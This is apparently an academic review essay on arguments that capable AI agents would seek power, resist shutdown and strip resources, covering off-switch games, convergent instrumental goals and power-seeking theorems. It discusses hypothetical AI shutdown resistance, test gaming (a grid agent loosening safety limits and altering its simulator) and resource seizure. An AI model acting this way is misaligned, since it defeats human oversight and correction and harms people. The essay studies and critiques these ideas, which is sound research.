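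The bound is not always large. If $V$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a 300-kilobyte file. Marklund and colleagues think the actual values are far more extreme. By their estimate, describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

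One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. As with the Outcome Pump, forbidding this trick would leave too many others. The theorem is probably the closest anyone has come to proving Yudkowsky's claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

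This result depends on the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad teaches the agent nothing about the next. Human values are not independent in this way. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would hardly shrink. But their argument assumes that reaching some outcome in a group is as hard as reaching any particular one. It is usually much easier, just as it is easier to get to Paris than to a particular doorstep in Paris. The result also covers only fixed objectives, and they leave open how much continually updating the objective would help.

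### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already studied this in their own model and proposed two remedies. One is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level. If the proxy matches people's utility in all other respects, any gain in the proxy then benefits people. But this is difficult because the robot has to preserve things that nobody has listed. The rule can also be too strict to be useful. In the land problem, keeping all 80 hectares of farmland would prevent the company from expanding the factory, even though people would benefit if it expanded by 30 hectares.

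The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot could greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy before the human can react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its proxy gains require.

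Under that assumption, they prove in Theorem 3 that the human should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones people currently care about most. Any efficient gain in the proxy is then also a gain for people, within some neighbourhood of the present state. The human has to choose again before the robot leaves that neighbourhood, so the robot must not change the world too quickly. In the land example, sensitivity is $1/a$ for the factory and $1/b$ for the farm. When the factory has 20 hectares, the human should tell the program to expand it. At 50 hectares the sensitivities are equal, so the human should tell the program to stop.

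If the two remedies are combined, so that each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the rest alone, the process converges to the best feasible state. This requires $U$ to be concave and $C$ convex, which again amounts to diminishing returns. It also requires the human to see the state of the world, know which attributes matter most at the moment, and remain able to change the proxy. But a robot optimising a fixed proxy would score higher on that proxy if it prevented the human from changing it.

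### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell's proposal is meant to remove that incentive. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he suggested that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had analysed the effect of such uncertainty in the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops the game further. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan, or it can let a human decide whether to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

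Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 4 on average. If the human knows whether the plan is good and always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 7 on average, because the human would block the plan whenever it was bad. The robot therefore prefers to leave the off switch alone, even though its only goal is to help.

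The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is still worth 5. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, since a robot that is 70% sure would also go ahead if the human were wrong 40% of the time.

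It also matters what the robot is uncertain about. A robot that is unsure how people weigh the factory against the colour of its roof, but is certain that farmland is worthless, still has a gap in its objective. Russell argues that the robot should give some probability to every logically possible preference. That would close the gap in principle, but the robot would then need a great deal of evidence about what people want.

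Some of that evidence may already be in the robot's surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a room contains an unbroken vase that its owner has been walking around, she probably wants it intact. Their algorithm considers what the owner might have been doing before the robot appeared, and infers which preferences would best explain the present state. In small simulated worlds, a robot using the algorithm avoided breaking a vase that its instructions didn't mention, and learned to harvest apples after seeing some in a basket. A rule against changing anything would have protected the vase but also prevented the robot from harvesting apples.

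The algorithm had to be given in advance the rules of each simulated world and the features that might matter. It also failed one of the tests, in which the vase was far from any route the owner would have taken. The robot could infer nothing about her wishes from finding the vase intact, and broke it.

This failure could be serious with a very capable machine, because the machine might be the first to change things that people have never had the power to change. The present state of the world is least informative about how much people care about those things. The 80 hectares of farmland are evidence that people want farmland only if they could have built on it and chose not to. Nobody chose the amount of oxygen in the air, and nobody has been able to use most of it up, so its present level is weak evidence of how much people care about it.

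## From extreme values to the loss of resources and power

Step 4 of the argument is that the variables pushed to extremes would include things people cannot live without. One reason is that people depend on the same land, energy and materials as almost any large project. Another is that people can interrupt a project, which gives the agent running it a reason to stop them. Bostrom makes both points in a footnote, saying that human beings might be threats to an agent and are certainly physical resources.

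In the land problem, the neighbours are connected to the company's program only because they eat what the farm grows. Suppose they can also ask a court to halt construction, and have a 10% chance of succeeding before the factory produces anything. The program's expected score then falls from about 4.6 to 4.1. The neighbours' access to the court is now another omitted variable coupled to the objective, and the best plan removes that access if doing so lowers the expected score by less than the court challenge would.

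### Survival, goals, improvement and resources

Omohundro and Bostrom arrived at their lists of convergent instrumental goals by asking what would help an agent achieve almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains the reasons using his chess robot, whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

The robot can't play after someone unplugs it. If the roboticist is likely to keep trying to unplug it, the robot's best plan may be to kill the roboticist, because its objective has no penalty for murder. The same reasoning favours sturdier hardware, and copies in several places in case one is damaged. Bostrom adds that this holds even if the robot doesn't value its own existence, as long as its goal extends into the future and it might help achieve that goal by surviving.

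For software that can copy itself, survival in the ordinary sense may matter much less. The robot could let someone scrap its body if another machine was running the same program with the same goal. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If someone altered the robot so that it also valued draughts, it would play less chess. Because the robot now values only chess, it would judge that change to be bad. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that might burn books if it let an arsonist change its goals.

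Both writers allow exceptions to the rule that an agent will try to keep its goals. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. It might delete a part of its goal that it will almost never need, if storing that part takes a lot of resources, or accept some of an enemy's goals to avoid destruction. In these three cases, changing the goal serves the agent's original goals, which is also the usual reason for keeping a goal. People also change their goals willingly. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

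Self-improvement is useful because its benefits last. A better search algorithm takes the robot some effort once and helps in every later game. Bostrom treats better reasoning and better technology as separate goals, but both are useful because they get the agent more of what it wants from the same inputs. Omohundro doubts that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. A robot that can't edit its own code, or is averse to doing so, could build another machine without those limits. He also expects such agents to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling between the three cities forever, wasting time and money on every trip.

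Bostrom is more doubtful about that last point. Inconsistent beliefs would let a clever bookmaker take your money, but they do you little harm if you never bet. Intelligence also takes resources to run, and an agent may reach a point where it needs less of it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

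Finally, the chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It could acquire these honestly, but nothing in its objective favours honesty, so Omohundro includes robbing banks among its options. Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest needs could use extra matter and energy for backups and defences. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the resources of other star systems to calculate better plans for the planet and to protect it. Acquiring those resources could also take little effort, since the agent would only need to build one self-copying probe to colonise much of the observable universe. Bostrom accepts that further acquisition may not be worthwhile for an agent without such technology, or for one with rivals of similar strength.

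These are good reasons to think that survival and resources would help with many goals, but they don't show that an agent would pursue them regardless of the harm to others. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that to infer a catastrophe from the usefulness of resources, we have to show that a wide range of agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The chess robot would do this because it cares only about chess.

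In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. For example, one plan might bring more money and another more allies.

### When an agent strips a region it doesn't care about

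Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to say exactly when an agent would take resources from a place whose fate doesn't matter to it. Their model divides the universe into $n$ regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Its actions in one region can affect another region only through the resources it gains or spends. Only the final state $s_i$ of each region counts, and the agent's utility is a sum with one term per region:

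$$U(s_1, \dots, s_n) = U_1(s_1) + \dots + U_n(s_n).$$

The agent is close to omniscient, and it always chooses a plan with the highest possible utility. It is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value in every state. The whole region is then an omitted variable.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if it gives back all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Building solar panels can be an example, since they eventually repay the energy it took to make them. The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Extra resources can't lower its score, so at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. Under the second, stronger theorem, *every* best plan takes something from the region if the resources from there would allow a better result elsewhere than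 the agent could get without them. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states.

Their main illustration is a toy world made of bits, and a version with two regions is enough to show how the theorems work. People live in region H, and the agent's score is the number of 1s in region A at the end. Each region has ten bits, which start as 0s in region A and 1s in region H. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently ruins the bit but yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

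If the agent leaves H alone, it can score at most 5, by burning five bits in A and using the energy to turn the other five into 1s. Its best plan is to destroy everything in H, burning all ten bits there for the energy to turn every bit in A into a 1 and score 10.

Suppose the agent also scores $w$ points for each 1 that remains in H. Leaving H alone is worth $5 + 10w$, and burning it is still worth 10, so the agent burns all of H if $w$ is below 0.5 and none of it if $w$ is above 0.5. The third theorem gives the same threshold, because the gain in A is 5 and the state of H can change the score by at most $10w$.

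The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region, which might be very little. If region A had started with six 1s and four 0s, an indifferent agent would have needed just four bits from H and would have had no reason either to burn or to spare the other six. The model also represents taking resources better than it represents survival. Because the agent is not part of the world it acts on, Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only crudely, for example by a state in which its actions no longer have any effect.

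They use the model to answer two reasons for optimism. One, from the physicist Frank Tipler, is that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave us alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could use the Earth's resources as well as those of space. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. By their figures, a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds another 100 million. But this reply depends on the agent always being able to use more. If the two-region example had an uninhabited third region with ten bits to burn, that region would supply all the energy the agent needs, and the agent would gain nothing from H.

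The other reason, from Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, is that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals too. In the model, this is true only while they yield more than force. Suppose people would give the agent six units of energy in return for something it can provide without using any, while seizing ten units would use up five. Trade gets it six units and force a net five, so it trades. If better weapons reduced the energy needed for force to one unit, it would gain nine by force and have no further reason to trade. Bostrom gives a similar warning about a machine that calculates digits of pi, which might cooperate with people for years and then destroy them once it expected that to yield more digits.

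Thorstad thinks we learn little from the theorems. He grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare, and he is not surprised that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat us badly too. The weight on region H is an input to the model, and he sees no reason why designers wouldn't make it large, in which case the agent would move resources *into* H. He also suggests capping the agent's utility, or reducing the score of any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

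In the two-region example, Thorstad is right that any weight above 0.5 protects every bit in H. But a large weight helps people only if the agent values the right things about their region. Suppose H starts with five 1s and five 0s, and people need it to stay that way. An agent that scores two points for each 1 in H will turn all five 0s into 1s, and giving H more weight won't stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this sort of result because they believe human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad objects that their theorems don't support this belief, and designers will certainly try to make the two sets of preferences match. The model is therefore good evidence about what a powerful maximiser with the wrong values would do, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

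### How little has to change

Losing some resources need not kill anyone, but Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that sufficiently large changes to the Earth probably would. They are concerned with *prepotent* AI, which would change the Earth on a global scale in ways that people could neither reverse nor stop. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, so a machine could survive many changes that would kill us.

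Critch and Krueger grant that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but argue that there are many routes. If human survival depended on 20 conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 64%. They conclude that most possible future states of the Earth are unsurvivable, so an arbitrary prepotent AI would probably kill us, just as we would probably die on an arbitrary planet.

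The comparison with planets is partly misleading, because the conditions on a random planet have no connection with human needs, while an AI would start from an Earth that already supports people and would have a reason to change only the conditions coupled to its objective. The conditions might also fail together, and if all 20 did, the chance of extinction would be 5% rather than 64%. The argument is stronger for an AI that keeps expanding, because it would affect more conditions, and each more severely.

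Critch and Krueger limit their conclusion to AI that people deploy without any effort to make it safe. The risk depends on which systems people are likely to build, which in turn depends on how much care they take. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which predicts catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. But they also cite research on organisations that have managed hazardous systems for decades without an incident.

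In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks each of these futures would lose nearly all its value because of a single omission. He claims that more than one omission would be this damaging, but not that every omission would be.

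Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose we rate pleasure and novelty from 0 to 10. If the value of a future is the product of the two, a future with perfect pleasure and no novelty is worth nothing. If it is the sum, the same future is worth 10 out of a possible 20. His examples are persuasive because pleasure seems to lose much of its value with endless repetition, but other parts of human value may depend less on each other. The examples also depend on a mind that controls the whole future and optimises it relentlessly, which an ordinary person who never got bored could not do.

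Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not develop something like boredom, even though trying new things is a good way to learn. Most maximisers would have no reason to want novelty for its own sake, so they would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found.

### Whether a machine needs a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think these fears come from mistaking a product of evolution for a feature of intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which AI never developed because it never had to evolve. "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled," they write in a passage quoted in the forum essay *The Selfish Machine*. They conclude that intelligence can serve whatever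 goals we set for it.

Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process in an online exchange later reposted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In this standard type of model, an agent's actions move it between states and earn it rewards. Russell's agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some small chance of switching the agent off, which would stop it fetching coffee, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no hatred, emotions or survival instinct.

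If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, the robot's expected value is 0.99 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he is right about his example, but only because pressing the button reduces the value by less than 0.01. If walking over to the button delayed the coffee and reduced its value by 0.02, the best plan would leave the human alone. A penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would have the same effect, but it wouldn't stop the robot from locking the human out of the kitchen if that worked just as well and didn't reduce the value.

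Russell's example therefore refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to resist being switched off. But it is consistent with LeCun and Zador's other claim, that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, because the robot is serving the goal somebody gave it. How hard it would be to give the robot a better goal remains an open question.

One suggestion is to make the goal conditional. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* criticises instrumental convergence for relying too heavily on an analogy with living things, and argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. For the coffee robot, the goal might be to fetch the coffee unless someone says stop. But if the robot scores 1 for the coffee and 0 for stopping when told, it has a reason to avoid hearing the order. If it scores 2 for stopping, it has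 a reason to provoke the order. The designers would have to balance the two rewards carefully, or find some other way to make the robot indifferent to whether the order comes.

Russell's reasoning may not apply to every machine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave much the same argument when a journalist asked him whether a chatbot had a survival instinct. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he applies it to any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals. Many programs can't create subgoals in the relevant sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers gave it. The program searches only through chess moves, so its search won't include disabling the roboticist, however much computing power it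 has.

This criticism of Omohundro's example is fair if we picture an ordinary chess program, but he was describing a robot that reasons about the world and its own future. *Fetch the Coffee*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes a coffee machine on wheels from an agent that has no built-in coffee routine and must work out how to get some. Only the agent could discover that being switched off would stop it from getting the coffee. Russell's argument therefore applies to the agent without being open to the search-space objection.

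### Whether a general intelligence could reconsider its goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They argued that a truly general intelligence could think about its goals as well as the means to them, so it could ask whether making paperclips was worth destroying humanity. Thorstad's related complaint, the "wise fool problem", is that arguments for catastrophe often assume a machine wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to recognise or respond to the reasons against doing so.

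Defenders of the argument can reply that defeating humanity takes only prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. They can also grant that the machine is able to reconsider its goal, but argue that it would judge any change by the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximiser considers giving up paperclips, it will predict that fewer paperclips would result, and count that against the change. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who asks why such a mind wouldn't notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. He answers that the human standards by which it is wrong exist in human brains, and won't appear in a machine by themselves.

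People can question their goals partly because they have so many. A banker might give up her career because she misses her children, but she would have no such reason if she cared only about money. A machine with a single goal would lack this inner conflict.

Thorstad answers that we can't simply assume such a machine. AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so a superintelligent one would presumably understand that most people think disempowering humanity is wrong. It might not care, but he thinks anyone who expects this has to argue for it.

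The replies to Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence would not necessarily abandon a destructive goal. They don't show that it would keep one, because they rest on the assumption that its goal is clear and fixed. A mind with several vague or conflicting goals might revise them by reflection, as people do, in which case a single fixed objective would describe it poorly. Such revision could lead it to care more about people or to lose whatever concern for them it had.

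## How many possible goals favour gaining power

Step 5 of the argument is that most of the objectives a mind could have would lead it to take what people need. But "most" is hard to define when infinitely many objectives would have this effect and infinitely many would not. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Counting won't settle which group is larger, just as it won't settle whether there are more even numbers than multiples of ten. We need a *probability measure* over goals, which gives the probability that a goal drawn at random belongs to each group.

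### The smallest case

Suppose an agent has two possible moves. One leads permanently to outcome A. The other lets the agent choose between outcomes B and C, which are also permanent. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the values it assigns to A, B and C independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values most. The move to A is best only if A comes top, which has a probability of 1/3, so the other move is best with a probability of 2/3. If the other move led to a choice among $n$ outcomes, the probability would be

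$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

Suppose an agent can either shut down (A) or keep running and do B or C. In this small example, most goals favour survival because two of the three outcomes require the agent to keep running.

The calculation assumes that the agent loses nothing by going to B or C, that it doesn't mind taking an extra step, and that the values it places on B and C are independent. Much of the dispute over step 5 is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

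### Turner's theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) extended this reasoning to Markov decision processes, the type of model Russell used for his coffee robot. They wanted to know whether there is reason to fear power-seeking machines, or whether the fear comes only from imagining machines as people. In their model, a *reward function* assigns a number to every state, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing the actions that collect as much reward as possible.

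They take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states, instead of picking one distribution over reward functions. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the 10 to A, and the other four give it to B or C. The same count holds for any three different numbers, so we get the 2/3 again without assuming that the values are independent.

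Turner and colleagues call the set of all shuffles an *orbit*. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many shuffles count for it as against it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split qualifies. They also prove that the reverse claim fails when one move offers strictly more options than another.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write it in capitals to mark the technical sense:

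$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^*(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*(s, \gamma)$ is the most reward an agent with reward function $R$ can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over reward functions. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the reward for its current state, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step.

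With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that has shut down has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of a single draw. An agent about to choose between B and C has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two draws. (This 2/3 is an amount of reward, and only happens to equal the probability in the smallest case.)

One of their theorems compares two moves, left and right. Suppose that swapping the labels on some states would turn the agent's options after going left into part of its options after going right. If the agent can reach the states on each side only by making the corresponding move, then going right is optimal for most reward functions.

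Few real environments are this symmetrical, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result about agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, only the states where they could end up matter. Such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any given state if it could settle in several others. It can pass through an ordinary state on its way to another, but it can't leave the shutdown state, so it has to avoid shutdown to settle anywhere else.

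They illustrate this with a situation in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost will kill the player if he goes left, but he can reach thousands of other possible endings if he goes right. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, even though most are nothing like the game's own scoring.

How many goals favour gaining power depends on the agent's patience. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. In the smallest case, it would compare A with the state where it chooses between B and C, and a random goal would favour each with probability 1/2.

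A position with more POWER is also not always better for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so a position that is enormously useful for a few goals can have higher POWER as a result, even if it is no use for most. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They haven't proved this, and say they don't yet formally understand when or why an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others. The theorems give good support to the claim that shutdown is a poor choice for most reward functions, in their sense of "most", but much less to the claim that most reward functions favour taking over the world.

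### Agents that fall short of the optimum

The theorems assume perfectly optimal agents, and no real agent is perfectly optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that the tendency to seek power depends on whether we can *retarget* the agent, not on whether it is optimal. Retargeting an agent means redirecting its behaviour from one kind of outcome to another by changing a setting.

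Suppose an agent reads a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the number is 1 and something else otherwise. It isn't maximising anything, but five of the six numbers lead it away from A. An agent that chooses A whatever the number has no such tendency.

The general theorem works in the same way. Suppose that each setting where the agent prefers A has $n$ rearrangements where it prefers something else, and that no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then the agent prefers something else in at least $n$ times as many settings as it prefers A.

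Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room. If we reward it for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, and it can find the best screen, it will almost always leave, because there are vastly more possible screens outside the room than inside it.

If we reward a learning program only for the items it carries, the majority of goals that lead it to leave the first room may be much smaller. Suppose the program can find a key in the first room and a sword three rooms away, and that it stays in the first room only when we make the key worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards will then make it leave. This guarantees only that at least half of the ways to shuffle the rewards lead it to leave. Rewards for whole screens therefore produce a far stronger tendency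 to leave than rewards for a few kinds of item, even in the same game.

A weak program may have no tendency to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, explores too poorly to get out, whatever rewards its trainers choose. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods are usually easier to retarget, because people want methods that work for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

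They also state some limits on the results. The theorems don't prove that anyone will build a dangerous agent. They aren't a cause for concern if the agent's goals match human interests, and they don't apply if we can't retarget its decisions. An agent that we can redirect only from one immediate action to another is also less worrying than one that we can redirect from one final outcome to another.

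A more basic reservation, given in a footnote, is that a capable trained agent isn't necessarily trying to obtain reward, as Turner had argued separately in 2022. Training uses rewards to adjust an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue reward in new situations. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the goals that agents would acquire from them. To connect the two, Turner and Tadepalli suppose that different rewards would train different goals into an agent, and they label this as speculation.

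### Gallow's random desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw unless somebody designs them carefully. He then asks which choices those desires are likely to favour if Sia is perfectly rational.

This is a different question from whether power would be useful to her. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the money less than the time it would take. In his definition, Bostrom infers from a goal's usefulness that agents are likely to pursue it, and Gallow thinks that inference fails.

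His model gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The expected number is the same for every world, and the actual number is equally likely to be above or below it. We can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another.

These worlds are very detailed and include what Sia herself does. If she wants digits of pi, she might also care whether she has to pause her calculations to collect humanity's atoms. Gallow thinks a realistic model has to allow for such preferences.

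When Sia faces a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, however we describe them. If her only choice is whether to seize some resources or leave them alone, she is as likely to prefer seizing them as not. Gallow finds three biases that can appear when she has more than two options or when one choice leads to another.

One is a bias towards options that leave less to chance, which he proves for normally distributed desires. Suppose Sia has three options: bring about one world for certain, bring about another for certain, or take a gamble spread evenly over an enormous number of worlds. Good and bad results in the gamble nearly cancel out, so its expected value is almost always close to average. The gamble is best only if both certain worlds are worse than average, which has a probability of about 1/4. Each certain world is best with a probability of about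 3/8.

Sia is also more likely to choose options that leave her more choices later. In Gallow's example, a game offers a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. With 100 prizes, there is a 99% probability that a random set of desires favours waiting on the first day. This holds whether she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it or decides afresh each day. Ninety-nine of the 100 possible plans begin with waiting, and the best of the 99 later prizes usually beats the first.

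Sia's third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep her desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them so that she will choose $a$. She is comparing one world with the better of two others, so if all three values come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires with a probability of 2/3. Gallow thinks the same mechanism will operate in many other decisions, but not all.

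Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. He uses a counterexample to show that an agent that wants more choices need not want to stay alive. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Even if she can pull the trigger at most twice, and her desires follow a normal distribution, taking the safe option immediately is her best plan only about 36% of the time. This is because more of her available plans start with pulling the trigger, and in the model, worlds where she dies are no worse for her, on average, than worlds where she lives.

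Gallow also doubts that any of the three biases points clearly towards human extinction. Exterminating people might leave much to chance, since the result would depend on how they responded. Other agents tend to force decisions on us, so Sia might face fewer choices in a world without people. She might want to stop people from altering her desires, but people could also help her satisfy those desires.

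An outcome may be improbable even when there is a real bias towards it. If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligence. He says that to learn more, we need careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

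His criticism of the step from "useful" to "likely to pursue" is convincing, but his results on resources depend more heavily on his measure. Under that measure, we can't infer anything about the value of a world with a million and one paperclips from the value of one with a million. The objectives that worry Bostrom are more orderly. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values each extra one, so almost anything that helps it make more is useful. If we drew goals from a measure that favoured goals based on simple quantities, resources would be useful much more often.

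That wouldn't make them useful for every goal. In a world with no paperclips, an agent that wants as few as possible needs resources only to stop others from making some. Gallow could also reply that a preference for simple quantities is a substantive assumption about what machines want, and that it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis. This is true, but it is also a substantive assumption that one world's value is independent of another's.

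### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about how the goal is drawn. An agent maximises expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Its goal is *randomly generated* if swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how likely a goal is, every region of possible goals has positive probability, and there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent.

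He measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent that can guarantee any of three outcomes has more power than one that can only toss a coin between two of them. He then defines several ways in which one option, X, can give an agent more power than another, Y, and proves how often an agent with a randomly generated goal would choose X when these are its only options.

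| X gives more power than Y if | The agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and some others | More often than not |
| X extends the range of lotteries beyond Y's in every direction | With probability 1 |
| X allows more than Y after we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| X extends the range in every direction after we relabel the outcomes | More often than not |

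These results also mean that some agents would take risks to gain power. If X extends Y's range in every direction, the agent strictly prefers X, so it would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get X, though perhaps only a very small one.

Tarsney uses the definitions to support some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could probably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival therefore gives an agent everything that death would, and usually more. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney is less sure about money and energy, because the assumption that they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

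This seems to contradict Gallow, who found no general bias towards survival, but the results differ mostly because they count different things as outcomes. Tarsney's argument assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether the world reaches a certain state because the agent died or because it sat still. Turner and colleagues also define goals over states, regardless of how the agent reached them. Gallow's agent, Sia, might care a lot about how a state came about. If every choice leads to its own separate set of worlds, no option can include everything that another allows, and only the definitions that use relabelling can apply.

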